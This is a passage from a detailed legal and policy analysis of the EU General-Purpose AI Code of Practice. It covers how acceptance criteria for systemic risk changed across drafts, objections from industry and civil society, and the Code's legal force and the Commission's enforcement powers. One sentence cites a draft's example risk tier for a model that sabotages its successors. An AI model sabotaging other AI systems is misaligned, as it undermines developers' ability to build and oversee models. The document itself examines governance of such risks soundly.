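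The explanation no longer holds for the final text, in which every tier must be defined at least by the model's capabilities. Two companies that both measure their models' hacking skill could use the same tests and compare their tiers. The chairs removed the main obstacle to a common scale but did not bring the scale back. They may have thought that test methods were changing too fast, or that providers would not accept a common scale.

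The final text also dropped the requirement to align with best practice. The third draft required a provider's criteria to match practices endorsed by widely recognised international bodies or groups of experts, or AI Office guidance where it existed, but Measure 4.1 of the final text requires neither. Signatories must still read the chapter in line with AI Office guidance, but that general rule, unlike the second draft, does not specifically mention the unacceptable level of risk.

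The final text also limits providers' freedom by requiring them to define each tier by capabilities, though they may add an estimate of expected harm. Under the second and third drafts, a company could have defined its tiers by expected harm alone, for example as a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributed to an attack with mass casualties. The third draft's example of a model that sabotages its successors would probably need rewriting to meet the final text, because it describes what the model does rather than what it can do.

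The chairs gave no reason for this change, but one of their earlier notes suggests a possible one. When they narrowed the forecasting duty in March, they cited participants' argument that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. The same argument applies to tiers, since a provider has to be able to tell whether a model has reached one.

The third draft, from March, also required providers to explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome, for instance by describing how the harm might come about. Measure 4.1 of the final text replaces this with a general duty to justify why using the tiers ensures acceptable risk. A good justification would still have to relate each tier to a harmful outcome, but the text does not say so. The explicit requirement would have been more useful in the final text than in the third draft, because providers can no longer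 define a tier by harm alone.

The list of risks that always need tiers also became shorter. The second draft named five, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The final text specifies four systemic risks and does not include discrimination, so tiers are no longer compulsory for it. The list stayed in the Code, although the AI Office had questioned in a box in the second draft whether such a list belonged there. The AI Office argued that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, and that its own guidelines might be a better place for the list.

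### Risks that are already below the limit

The second draft addressed the objection that acceptance criteria let a provider stop mitigating risk too early. Under Measure 13.1, a provider's conditions for not proceeding had to cover failure to keep risk below the level it had defined as unacceptable, and also failure to "appropriately" mitigate risk that was already below that level.

In the third draft, the chairs moved and softened this duty. The Framework's conditions for not proceeding now mentioned only the unacceptable level. But Commitment II.6 still required safety mitigations to reduce risks to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". A provider that failed to do this would have broken a commitment, though not necessarily one that barred it from releasing the model.

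The phrase does not appear in the final text. Once risks are acceptable, Commitment 5 contains no separate duty to reduce them further.

The company that passed its own test with one successful attack in 250 could have halved that rate with a cheap filter. Under the second draft, it could hardly have claimed to have mitigated the risk appropriately without the filter, and its own Framework should have stopped it from proceeding. The third draft would also have required the filter, as a matter of mitigation. Under the final text, the company can argue that it has done enough without the filter.

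This is probably the hardest of the unexplained changes to defend under Article 55, which makes no exception for acceptable risks. The chairs may have believed that the word "appropriate" in Commitment 5 already covered further reductions. The AI Office could adopt that reading, but a signatory could reasonably reply that the drafters stated the duty explicitly in March and then removed it.

### Margins, forecasts and deadlines

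The safety margin became much broader. The second draft required providers to include one when justifying why they expected their safeguards to reduce an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level, but not when deciding whether a model had reached a risk tier. The third draft kept the margin in the test of whether safeguards were enough, but required it to be "sufficiently wide" and to reflect "empirical uncertainty", including doubts about whether safeguards would still work in future.

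In the final text, the margin applies to the whole acceptance determination. This would have mattered to the invented company that treated its cyber tier as reached only because it had added 15 points to the measured score. The second draft's rule on margins would not have required those 15 points. The company would have had to test its model thoroughly under another commitment, but it could then have relied on the measured score. This change is the clearest case of the final text limiting providers more than any of the drafts did, and the chairs did not explain it.

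The second draft required providers to forecast when they would reach each tier they had not yet reached, and to name milestones they expected on the way. In March, the chairs narrowed this duty to tiers that depended on specific capabilities and allowed providers to use joint forecasts, for example through industry groups. But they also asked for more detail on each estimate, including its assumptions, justification and any uncertainty.

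The final text narrowed the duty again. Under the December draft, a company with four unreached tiers for cyber offence would have had to make four forecasts, but now it has to make only one, for the next tier. This loses little, because the AI Office most needs to know about the next tier, and a forecast for the one after that would be much less reliable.

The deadline for having a Framework also changed. The second draft required one before the final training run started, so a provider would have had to set its acceptance criteria before it had any results from the new model. The third draft required one when the provider planned the model's development, and at the latest four weeks after it notified the AI Office. The chairs described this as clarifying the trigger, but it gave more time to a company that realises only during training that its model will cross the threshold for systemic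 risk. Such a company could set its criteria after seeing early results. The final text kept the four-week deadline.

The third draft had stricter rules for the training period than the final text. A provider had to set milestones before training began, such as every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute. At each milestone, it had to assess whether the model might reach a tier for which it lacked adequate safeguards before the next one and, if so, put those safeguards in place first. It also needed procedures for spotting changes that would justify pausing development. These provisions showed how a duty to stop could work during a training run. The final text requires only the lighter tests, at points the provider chooses.

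The chairs partly reversed one of their changes. The second draft required providers to reassess a released model at least every six months. The third replaced this with more flexible triggers, to avoid creating unnecessary work. The final text restored the six-month interval for updates on a provider's most capable models, with some exceptions.

### The legal reasons the drafters gave

The final note on the legal basis of Commitment 4 cites only Article 55(1), but the second draft was more specific. It cited points (b) and (d) of that paragraph, the duties to mitigate systemic risks and to provide adequate cybersecurity, as the basis for the decision on whether to proceed. It described the purpose of the decision as "mitigating residual risks where safety and security mitigations are insufficient"; in other words, the drafters saw holding a model back as the last form of mitigation.

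This is the best available justification for a duty to stop, but unfortunately it is missing from the final text. The drafters still assumed that holding back was compulsory above a certain level of risk.

In the third draft, the acceptance criteria were part of the commitment on the Framework. For that commitment, the chairs cited Article 55(1) and Article 56(2)(d), which contains a proportionality requirement. They wrote in Commitment II.5 that providers should compare risks with the criteria to keep mitigations proportionate to the risks. The criteria thus had a stated purpose with a basis in the Act, which is stronger support than the reference to Article 55(1) alone.

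In July, the chairs moved the criteria to a separate commitment and removed both the citation of Article 56(2)(d) and the stated purpose. Removing the citation looks more like part of a general decision about which articles to cite than a sign of doubts about acceptance criteria in particular. In March, the chairs had also cited Article 56(2)(d) for risk identification and risk analysis, and the final text does not cite it as the basis for any commitment. The drafters' best arguments for the legal basis of Commitment 4 now appear only in an abandoned draft.

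## What industry and civil society objected to

Technology companies and their trade bodies complained about the Code throughout its drafting, but few of their public statements opposed the rule that a provider must decide in advance which risks are acceptable. They complained more often about copyright, compulsory outside evaluation and paperwork. Civil society groups mostly wanted stricter rules. One of the most detailed critics among them praised the acceptance provisions and wanted them to cover more risks.

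Most of the detailed objections date from March 2025, when the chairs published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants had until 30 March to comment through a survey. The public can read only the comments that participants released, so companies may have criticized the acceptance criteria more in private than in public.

### The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act

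Meta, which develops the Llama models, announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also feared that it would hold back the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. In the remarks Kroet quotes, he does not identify a particular measure.

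It is therefore unclear whether Commitment 4 contributed to Meta's refusal. There is some reason to doubt that it did, since Meta made the Seoul commitments in 2024 and in February 2025 published its own framework, under which it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Meta may still have disliked having to justify its limits to a regulator.

CCIA Europe, a trade body for technology companies, had made the same general complaint eight days earlier, when the final Code came out. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), policy manager Boniface de Champris said that key measures still went beyond the Act's agreed scope and objectives. He cited external evaluation as a disproportionate safety measure and thought the copyright rules had got worse since the previous draft. He also warned that signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign.

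Other associations were slightly more positive. Euronews (2025) reported on 12 March that DOT Europe, which lobbies for internet companies, considered the third draft somewhat improved but thought some provisions still went beyond the Act. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve digital associations wrote an open letter calling the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and its reporting duties too cumbersome.

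The German internet association eco gave a fuller reason in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (28 March 2025). It argued that the Act already represents a democratically agreed balance of interests, so any additions should go through the legislature. Its main example was again outside evaluation, which recital 114 mentions as an option but not a duty.

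That argument would apply at least as well to Commitment 4, because neither Article 55 nor recital 114 mentions acceptance criteria. But eco did not use it against that commitment, perhaps because a company sets its own acceptance criteria but has to give outside evaluators access to its systems.

Google lobbied partly through national governments. *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, lists six papers on the Code that Google's German subsidiary sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. One, sent to the economics ministry in January, was 102 pages long. Google said it wanted a Code with workable obligations that matched the Act.

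When Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign, it said it was still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. An acceptance determination could slow an approval, but Google did not say which steps it meant. xAI's choice is easier to interpret because it signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which contains the acceptance criteria, and called the copyright rules an overreach.

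In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the United States government, through its Mission to the EU, had written to the Commission to argue against adopting the Code in its existing form. The reported objection was to the Code as a whole.

The European Commission's standing answer to the charge of overreach was that the Code is a "voluntary tool", as *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes it. The Commission had also said in late 2024 that the Code could contain some additional commitments if providers needed them to comply effectively. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*, the consumer organisation BEUC accepted that the Act limits the Code but said that the law had left "ample margin" for stronger consumer protection than the draft offered.

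*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, takes a third position and treats the dispute as a false choice, since a code can translate legal duties into practice, record good practice, and let companies voluntarily commit to more than the law requires. The danger is that companies will stop volunteering if the regulator enforces these extra commitments as strictly as the legal minimum. One proposed remedy was for the Commission to promise not to take enforcement action when a company breaks a purely voluntary commitment.

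The chairs didn't separate the commitments that go beyond the Act from those that don't. No commitment in the final chapter is labelled as going beyond the Act, so the text doesn't support a company that thinks Commitment 4 does.

Industry bodies agreed that the Code had improved by July but disagreed about how much. The German digital association Bitkom found the final version simpler and closer to the Act than the early drafts, but its *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) warned of difficult risk assessments and heavy bureaucracy. "Closer to the Act" is only partly true of the acceptance provisions, because the final text has a firmer rule against proceeding than the third draft did, and Article 55 contains no such rule.

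### Outside evaluation, forecasts and manipulation

Two unsigned industry papers in the same German register are much more specific than the public statements. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* calls for measures that are less prescriptive and more "outcome-oriented". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* goes through the safety rules and suggests amendments. Neither paper calls for removing the acceptance criteria.

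One objection was to an early report on each model. Under the third draft, a provider had to send the AI Office capability forecasts, a list of potential systemic risks, and its plans for assessing and mitigating them within four weeks of notifying the Office about the model. The provider would often still be training the model at that point. The paper on the third draft says the report would likely be "premature, incomplete, and misleading" because the most informative tests come later.

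The industry paper proposes relying instead on the provider's Framework during development and the Model Report at release. The Framework is where a provider sets out its acceptance criteria, so the paper accepts having such criteria and applying them throughout development. Without the early report, however, the AI Office learns much less about a particular model before the provider is ready to release it, and by then the provider has a strong interest in going ahead.

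Outside evaluation drew more criticism than any other safety rule. According to the paper on the third draft, few outsiders can assess systemic risks competently, and no standards yet exist for judging who is qualified. It proposes that the Code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when a model poses more risk than existing ones, the provider lacks in-house expertise, and qualified assessors are available. The main dangers eco saw were to trade secrets and model security. It also argued that providers know their models best and have their own interest in reducing risk.

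The shortage of evaluators was a fair point, but the appeal to self-interest is weaker. A provider chooses its tier, runs the test and decides whether the result is acceptable, and it earns money only if it accepts the result. An outside evaluator is one of the few checks on this process. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025), the digital rights group CDT Europe wanted the chairs to keep the requirement for outside evaluation but thought it too narrow. Outside evaluators had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified, so they did not have to point out any it had missed.

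eco and the industry paper on the third draft also objected to making harmful manipulation a compulsory risk. They argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model, such as a companion app, so the model's developer can't measure it well or foresee every use. Article 5 of the Act separately bans certain manipulative AI practices. The objection to including manipulation bears more directly on measurable tiers than the industry's other objections, and METR's later template, which leaves the tier for manipulation blank, supports it.

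The table compares the main requests in the two papers with what the chairs did next.

| Draft | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Fewer prescriptive measures and targets | The third draft dropped the numerical performance indicators |
| Second | No fixed six-monthly reporting | The third draft used flexible triggers instead, but the final text requires six-monthly updates for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions |
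| Second | Looser rules on access for outside evaluators | The third draft strengthened the duty to obtain outside assessments |
| Third | Merge overlapping commitments | Sixteen commitments on systemic risk became ten |
| Third | Drop the early report on each model | The final text has no such report, and the Framework has to forecast only the next tier |
| Third | Make outside assessment optional | It is still the rule, with exceptions, for example if an early search finds no qualified evaluator |
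| Third | Take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list | It is still on the list, and signatories must define a tier for it |

The chairs rejected industry's requests for looser requirements on outside checks and on the manipulation tier, the two requests that would have weakened the acceptance decision most. These refusals are better evidence of how much influence industry had than the changes it did get, because the chairs may have had other reasons for making those changes.

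### What companies were already doing

Complaints that the Code was impractical raised the question of how much of it companies already did. In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (April 2025), Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each measure in the sixteen commitments on systemic risk, they collected matching passages from safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents.

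For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. One would expect plenty of precedent for acceptance criteria, since the companies' safety frameworks consist largely of capability thresholds and the corresponding safeguards. The chairs cited nine such frameworks in an explainer on the third draft.

The study has limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues point out. They did not assess whether any company complied with the law or take a view on what the Code should require. A published promise is also not evidence that the company keeps it. A relevant passage may match only part of a measure. For example, a company might have published a capability threshold, which was a precedent for the draft's risk tiers, without explaining why the risk below that threshold was acceptable, as the draft also required.

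Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that the third draft was wholly impractical. It is a much weaker response to Meta and CCIA Europe, which complained that the measures exceed the Act, because many companies had voluntarily done things that no law required.

The Code's similarity to existing company practice can also count against it. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the influence of large American companies might reduce the project to legitimising what they already did. This criticism is partly right about Commitment 4. A company that already had capability thresholds would not have to change its approach much, but it would have to justify the thresholds to the AI Office and could not quietly abandon them.

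The chairs had said they wanted to make compliance easy by building on frameworks that many companies already used. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from civil society groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and The Future Society, replied that only one of the frameworks cited in the explainer was meant to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination. If the chairs started from company practice, they risked repeating its omissions.

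### The dispute over fundamental-rights risks

In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination, privacy and other risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". Providers had to set risk tiers only for risks on the main list, so they no longer had to set them for discrimination.

CDT Europe welcomed the unacceptable tier as a way of making companies set "red lines", along with the new requirement to identify processes for deciding not to release a model. It called this safeguard "crucial for fundamental rights risks" and objected that it would not apply to them.

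A week later, on 25 March, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to protest that the draft presented mandatory obligations as "entirely voluntary", according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported their concern that the Commission might be trying to please the Trump administration. One signatory, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, criticised a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", quoted in DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). The negotiators said they had never intended to make these risks optional.

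The lawmakers and eco made much the same constitutional argument, that unelected drafters were rewriting a political bargain. The lawmakers thought the drafters were removing part of it, while eco thought they were adding to it.

The chairs' main argument for the change relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination arguably fails that test, because an old or small model can also discriminate against job applicants. CDT Europe replied that a widely used model can spread a familiar harm on a new scale, and that some rights risks grow with capability. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but could be more prejudiced against its speakers.

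Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh set out three ways to read the definition of systemic risk in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026). The narrowest reading excludes a whole category of risk if older models also present it. The widest covers any risk that comes from an ability the most advanced models have, such as generating text, even if other models share that ability. They prefer a wide reading but conclude that the law supports one in between, under which a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly worse.

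On that reading, discrimination can qualify but doesn't always, so the chairs were wrong if they thought it never could, as were the lawmakers if they thought it always does. The research on dialect is the right kind of evidence, but a finding about one dialect doesn't establish that advanced models worsen discrimination in general. The negotiators' memories of what they intended carry limited weight, because courts interpret the text that the legislators adopted.

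The chairs also argued that other laws dealt better with these risks. CDT Europe went through the laws they named and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover every product built on a powerful model. Where they do apply, the product's maker has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which may leave out a bias in the underlying model.
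- Under the General Data Protection Regulation, authorities decide case by case whether the law applies to a given model, and providers choose among suggested safeguards.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights.

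These gaps are a good reason to want the Code to cover such risks, but they are not evidence that Article 55 covers them, since the legislators may have left them out. Industry was pleased with the narrower list. In its position paper, eco commended the focus on high-impact capabilities and said that it did not compromise safety.

The final text only partly met the critics' objections. Fundamental rights are now one of the five broad types of risk that every signatory must consider when it looks for systemic risks, so considering them is no longer optional. But discrimination and privacy are not among the four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues call the outcome a compromise and doubt whether providers and the AI Office will pay much attention to risks outside those four.

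A provider that concludes its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination must set acceptance criteria for that risk, but it doesn't have to use tiers if they are unsuitable. It needs no such criteria if it concludes that advanced models pose no greater risk of discrimination than other models.

Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told IAPP in July that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while providers had "obtained important concessions". He and Michael McNamara, co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the Act, then urged every provider to sign the whole Code, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

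### Whether regulators should set the limits

Some critics thought that providers should not decide how much risk is too much, or that they should at least have to state the limit in numbers. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a risk management framework in early 2025 in which a developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably a quantitative one, and then derives capability levels and safeguards from it. The Code requires providers to set capability levels but not a risk tolerance.

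In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds for selected risks in eight categories, including discrimination. Because little data exists, they advised policymakers and companies to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Their work suggests that the chairs could have asked for a threshold for discrimination too, although it does not show that a threshold defined by model capabilities, as the final Code requires for tiers, would suit that risk.

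The closest the chairs came to a reply was in March, when they removed the requirement for a common scale of risk tiers, saying that providers needed flexibility. Industry's argument against outside assessors also applies to numerical limits, because if nobody can yet test reliably for a risk, a precise limit on it may look rigorous without being so.

However, one of industry's own demands supports a public limit. The paper on the second draft asks the chairs to define outcomes and let companies choose the methods. A regulator would be doing that if it set the maximum tolerable risk of a mass-casualty attack and let each company work out how to stay below it. The paper does not suggest such a limit, and most companies would probably have disliked one.

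The drafts moved away from the critics on this point, since Measure 4.1 of the final July 2025 text no longer ties the tiers to any outside benchmark. Critics who wanted public or numerical limits got less than the chairs had offered in December 2024.

Publication might have made up for some of this, because journalists and researchers can criticise a lax limit if they can read it. CDT Europe complained that the third draft made publication of Frameworks and Model Reports the exception, whereas the second had encouraged it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that took part in three of the four working groups, also objected to weaker transparency in the third draft. In a summary of its comments, it described the requirements as moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Under the final Code, signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks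 and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

### Whether providers had too much influence

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in spring 2025 that technology companies had weakened the Code through better access to the chairs. Its main evidence was the workshops for model providers. According to the group's *Coded for Privileged Access*, fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Office had approved nearly four hundred organisations to take part in the drafting.

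The Act gives some support to the AI Office's defence that the Code was mainly addressed to providers, because it gives providers a larger part in the drafting than civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society.

Civil society organisations later had their own workshop, on 24 March 2025, for which BEUC thanked the organisers. But it came five months after the first provider workshop and less than a week before the deadline for comments on the last published draft. By then, BEUC expected only limited changes.

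Unequal access is well documented, but there is less evidence of how it affected the acceptance provisions. Providers gained more freedom over where to set their limits, which fits Corporate Europe Observatory's account. Over the same months, however, the chairs tightened the rule against proceeding, widened the safety margin and kept outside evaluation despite sustained industry opposition. Companies with that much access might have been expected to win on outside evaluation more than on any other issue.

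In their open letter, civil society groups gave a more modest explanation. They feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Every large provider has some leverage over a voluntary code, whether or not it attends a workshop, because it can refuse to sign. Meta's refusal shows that this leverage was real and that the concessions did not satisfy everyone.

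## What legal force the acceptance provisions have

The Code binds nobody by itself, so Meta could refuse to sign it. Refusing did not release Meta from Article 55, which applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk. Commitment 4 gets limited legal force through that article. A signatory can use its acceptance criteria as evidence that it meets the Act's duties, and the Commission takes Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but it cannot fine a company simply for breaking the Code.

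### From a signature to legal effect

A company joins by signing a form in which it commits to follow the Code. Twenty-six companies did so in the summer of 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and much smaller firms such as Germany's Aleph Alpha. Commitment 4 has no practical effect for a signatory without a systemic-risk model. For the others, the signature is a public promise but not a contract with the Commission. It would have had little effect under the Act if the authorities had later found the Code inadequate.

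CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission published an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, though the Code remains non-binding. The AI Board made its own assessment. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission also expected to keep monitoring the Code and perhaps adapt it.

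A code is adequate if it covers the obligations in the Act, even if it also adds requirements. The Commission's opinion on the Code's adequacy therefore does not settle whether Article 55 itself requires acceptance criteria.

Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on the assessed Code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55(1) until a harmonised standard exists. If the AI Office asks a signatory how it mitigates the risk of a cyberattack, it can produce its Framework and Model Report and explain how it followed them. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, so they do not have to defend a method of their own.

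### Why adherence is not a presumption of conformity

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, only compliance with a European harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, and only for the obligations the standard covers. The Code's own text also rules out treating adherence as conclusive evidence of compliance. Some writers greatly overstate the benefit of signing. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, for example, treats adherence to an adequate code as a "presumption of conformity".

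Harmonised standards and the Code differ in who has to prove what. If a harmonised standard allowed one successful attack in 200 and a provider met that limit, the Commission would have to presume that the provider complied unless it had evidence to the contrary. A signatory that meets the same limit in its own Framework has only a piece of evidence, which the Commission can weigh against everything else it knows.

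Adherence to Commitment 4 is also weaker evidence than adherence to most other parts of the chapter, because each company writes its own acceptance criteria. If a company applies them correctly, it has shown that its model meets those criteria, but the Commission still has to ask whether they were strict enough. By contrast, a company that encrypts its model's parameters as the Code requires has taken a specific measure against theft.

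### What "approved" meant before the Omnibus

Under Article 55(2), a provider that does not adhere to an *approved* code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The original Act did not make clear how a code became approved, which could have undermined the legal force described above.

Article 56(6) originally set out two procedures that might count as approving a code. In the first, the AI Office and the Board had to assess whether the code was adequate and publish the result. In the second, the Commission could "approve" the code by an implementing act and give it "general validity" in the Union. Only the second procedure used the word "approve", which is a good reason to think that only an implementing act counted. On that reading, the Code was not an approved code on 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply, so every signatory technically still had to show alternative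 means of compliance.

The better argument was that an adequacy assessment was enough, without an implementing act. EU data protection law separates a regulator's approval of a code from a later Commission decision to give it general validity, and Article 56 seems to be based on that model. It also made sense to require a light procedure for a limited legal effect and a formal one for a larger effect. In one of its published answers about the Code, the Commission suggested that an implementing act was needed, but its guidelines of July 2025 accepted an adequacy assessment as enough.

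The effect of general validity was also unclear. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares it to German labour law, where the state can extend a collective agreement to every employer in a sector. On that reading, Commitment 4 would have bound Meta. A narrower reading, closer to data protection law, would only have extended the Code's territorial reach. On a third reading, the Code would have remained a means of proof but become the only one, so non-signatories could not have used another.

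### The law since July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, ended most of this dispute. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate after considering the Board's opinion. It can no longer approve a code by implementing act or give it general validity.

In recital 41, the legislators explain that codes "have limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so approval by implementing act is not strictly necessary. They add that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate, citing Articles 53(4) and 54(2). Article 54 covers the representatives that non-EU companies must appoint, so they evidently meant Article 55(2) rather than 54(2).

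The Omnibus did not amend Article 55(2), which still uses the word "approved". Article 56(6) now contains only one procedure, so "approved" almost certainly means "assessed as adequate". The Omnibus has no transitional rule for the August 2025 assessment, which the authorities made under the old procedure. That should not matter much, because an amendment does not normally cancel a finding that was valid when made, and the Commission and the Board had both given their views.

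The Commission can still write rules for every provider, but the process is longer. Under the last paragraph of the amended *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, it may adopt common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The AI Office would therefore have to find the Code inadequate before the Commission could use this power to make acceptance criteria compulsory for all providers. The Commission could also adopt common specifications under Article 41, but only after requesting a harmonised standard and failing to get a satisfactory one.

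### Signing only one chapter

Because xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, it can rely on the Code for Article 55 but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. On Commitment 4, xAI is in the same position as Anthropic or Google. A company that signed only the other two chapters would count as a non-signatory for all provisions on acceptable risk.

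The Act does not expressly allow a provider to sign only one of the Code's three chapters, as xAI did. Article 56(7) lets a provider without systemic-risk models limit its adherence to the Article 53 duties, and it mentions no other form of partial adherence. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a provider that opts out of a chapter as losing the benefits of adherence for that chapter only. One could object that the authorities assessed a single Code, so a company that follows a third of it does not adhere to an approved code. But the Commission's approach is sensible because the chapters cover separate obligations, and it is hard to see who would challenge it in court.

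The Commission's position concerns whole chapters, so it does not support signing the Safety and Security Chapter without Commitment 4. A company that did so would also have no target for its safety mitigations, because Commitments 5 and 6 both aim at risks that are "acceptable" under Commitment 4.

### The Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the Commission has had these powers over providers of general-purpose models:

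| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| 93(1)(b) | Request mitigation measures | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
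| 93(1)(c) | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined. Point (a), as the European Commission's *Article 93* reproduces it, lets the Commission ask providers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it omits Article 55. The Commission therefore cannot use point (a) to ask a provider to write acceptance criteria, even if it believes that Article 55 requires them. It would have to evaluate the model, find serious cause for concern and request mitigation under point (b), or impose a fine without making a request first.

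Point (c) is the most drastic measure, yet it does not expressly require a prior evaluation. The Commission would probably want one anyway, since it would have to convince a court that withdrawing the model was proportionate.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and hosting infrastructure, up to the full access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried. This access matters for acceptance criteria because the AI Office can rerun the provider's own tests to check whether the model is below a risk tier.

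The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens fine proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely at first sight. This power may be open to challenge because Article 101(6) authorises the Commission to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and a temporary sales ban seems to go further than that. In the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the legislators granted the power to order interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the new rule only governs timing.

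The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers, including on-site inspections and daily penalty payments, but only for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The Office cannot use these powers to enforce Article 55 against the underlying model.

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover.

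### A signatory that follows its criteria

Suppose a signatory sets a limit of one successful attack in 200 and releases a model whose rate is one in 250, including a safety margin. The signatory has met its commitment under Measure 4.2, but if it never properly justified the limit, it has still broken Measure 4.1.

Even if the justification is sound, the company may have breached Article 55, for instance by leaving out a cheap filter that would have halved the risk. The AI Office could request the company's reasoning under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. If the evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could request that the company add the filter.

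A fine would be much harder to defend. The Commission would have to show that the company was at least negligent, and the company would answer that it had carefully followed a text the Commission had assessed as adequate. The company might also invoke legitimate expectations, the principle that an authority may not go back on clear assurances. Because the Code warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, that argument would not block a finding of infringement, but it should carry some weight against a penalty. Most likely, the Commission would discuss the filter with the company.

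In such a conversation, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, a provider may offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding by decision (Article 93(3), ai-act-law.eu). A company could, for example, promise to keep the success rate of attacks below one in 400. This is one of the few ways a numerical limit on a model's risk could become legally binding on a particular company. If the company breaks the commitment, the Commission may reopen its proceedings. The provisions on models do not make the breach a separate ground for a fine, although the new rules on AI systems do.

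### A signatory that releases a model its criteria rule out

In the second case, the company's limit is again one failure in 200, but the model fails one time in 50 and the company releases it anyway. The release clearly breaches Measure 4.2.

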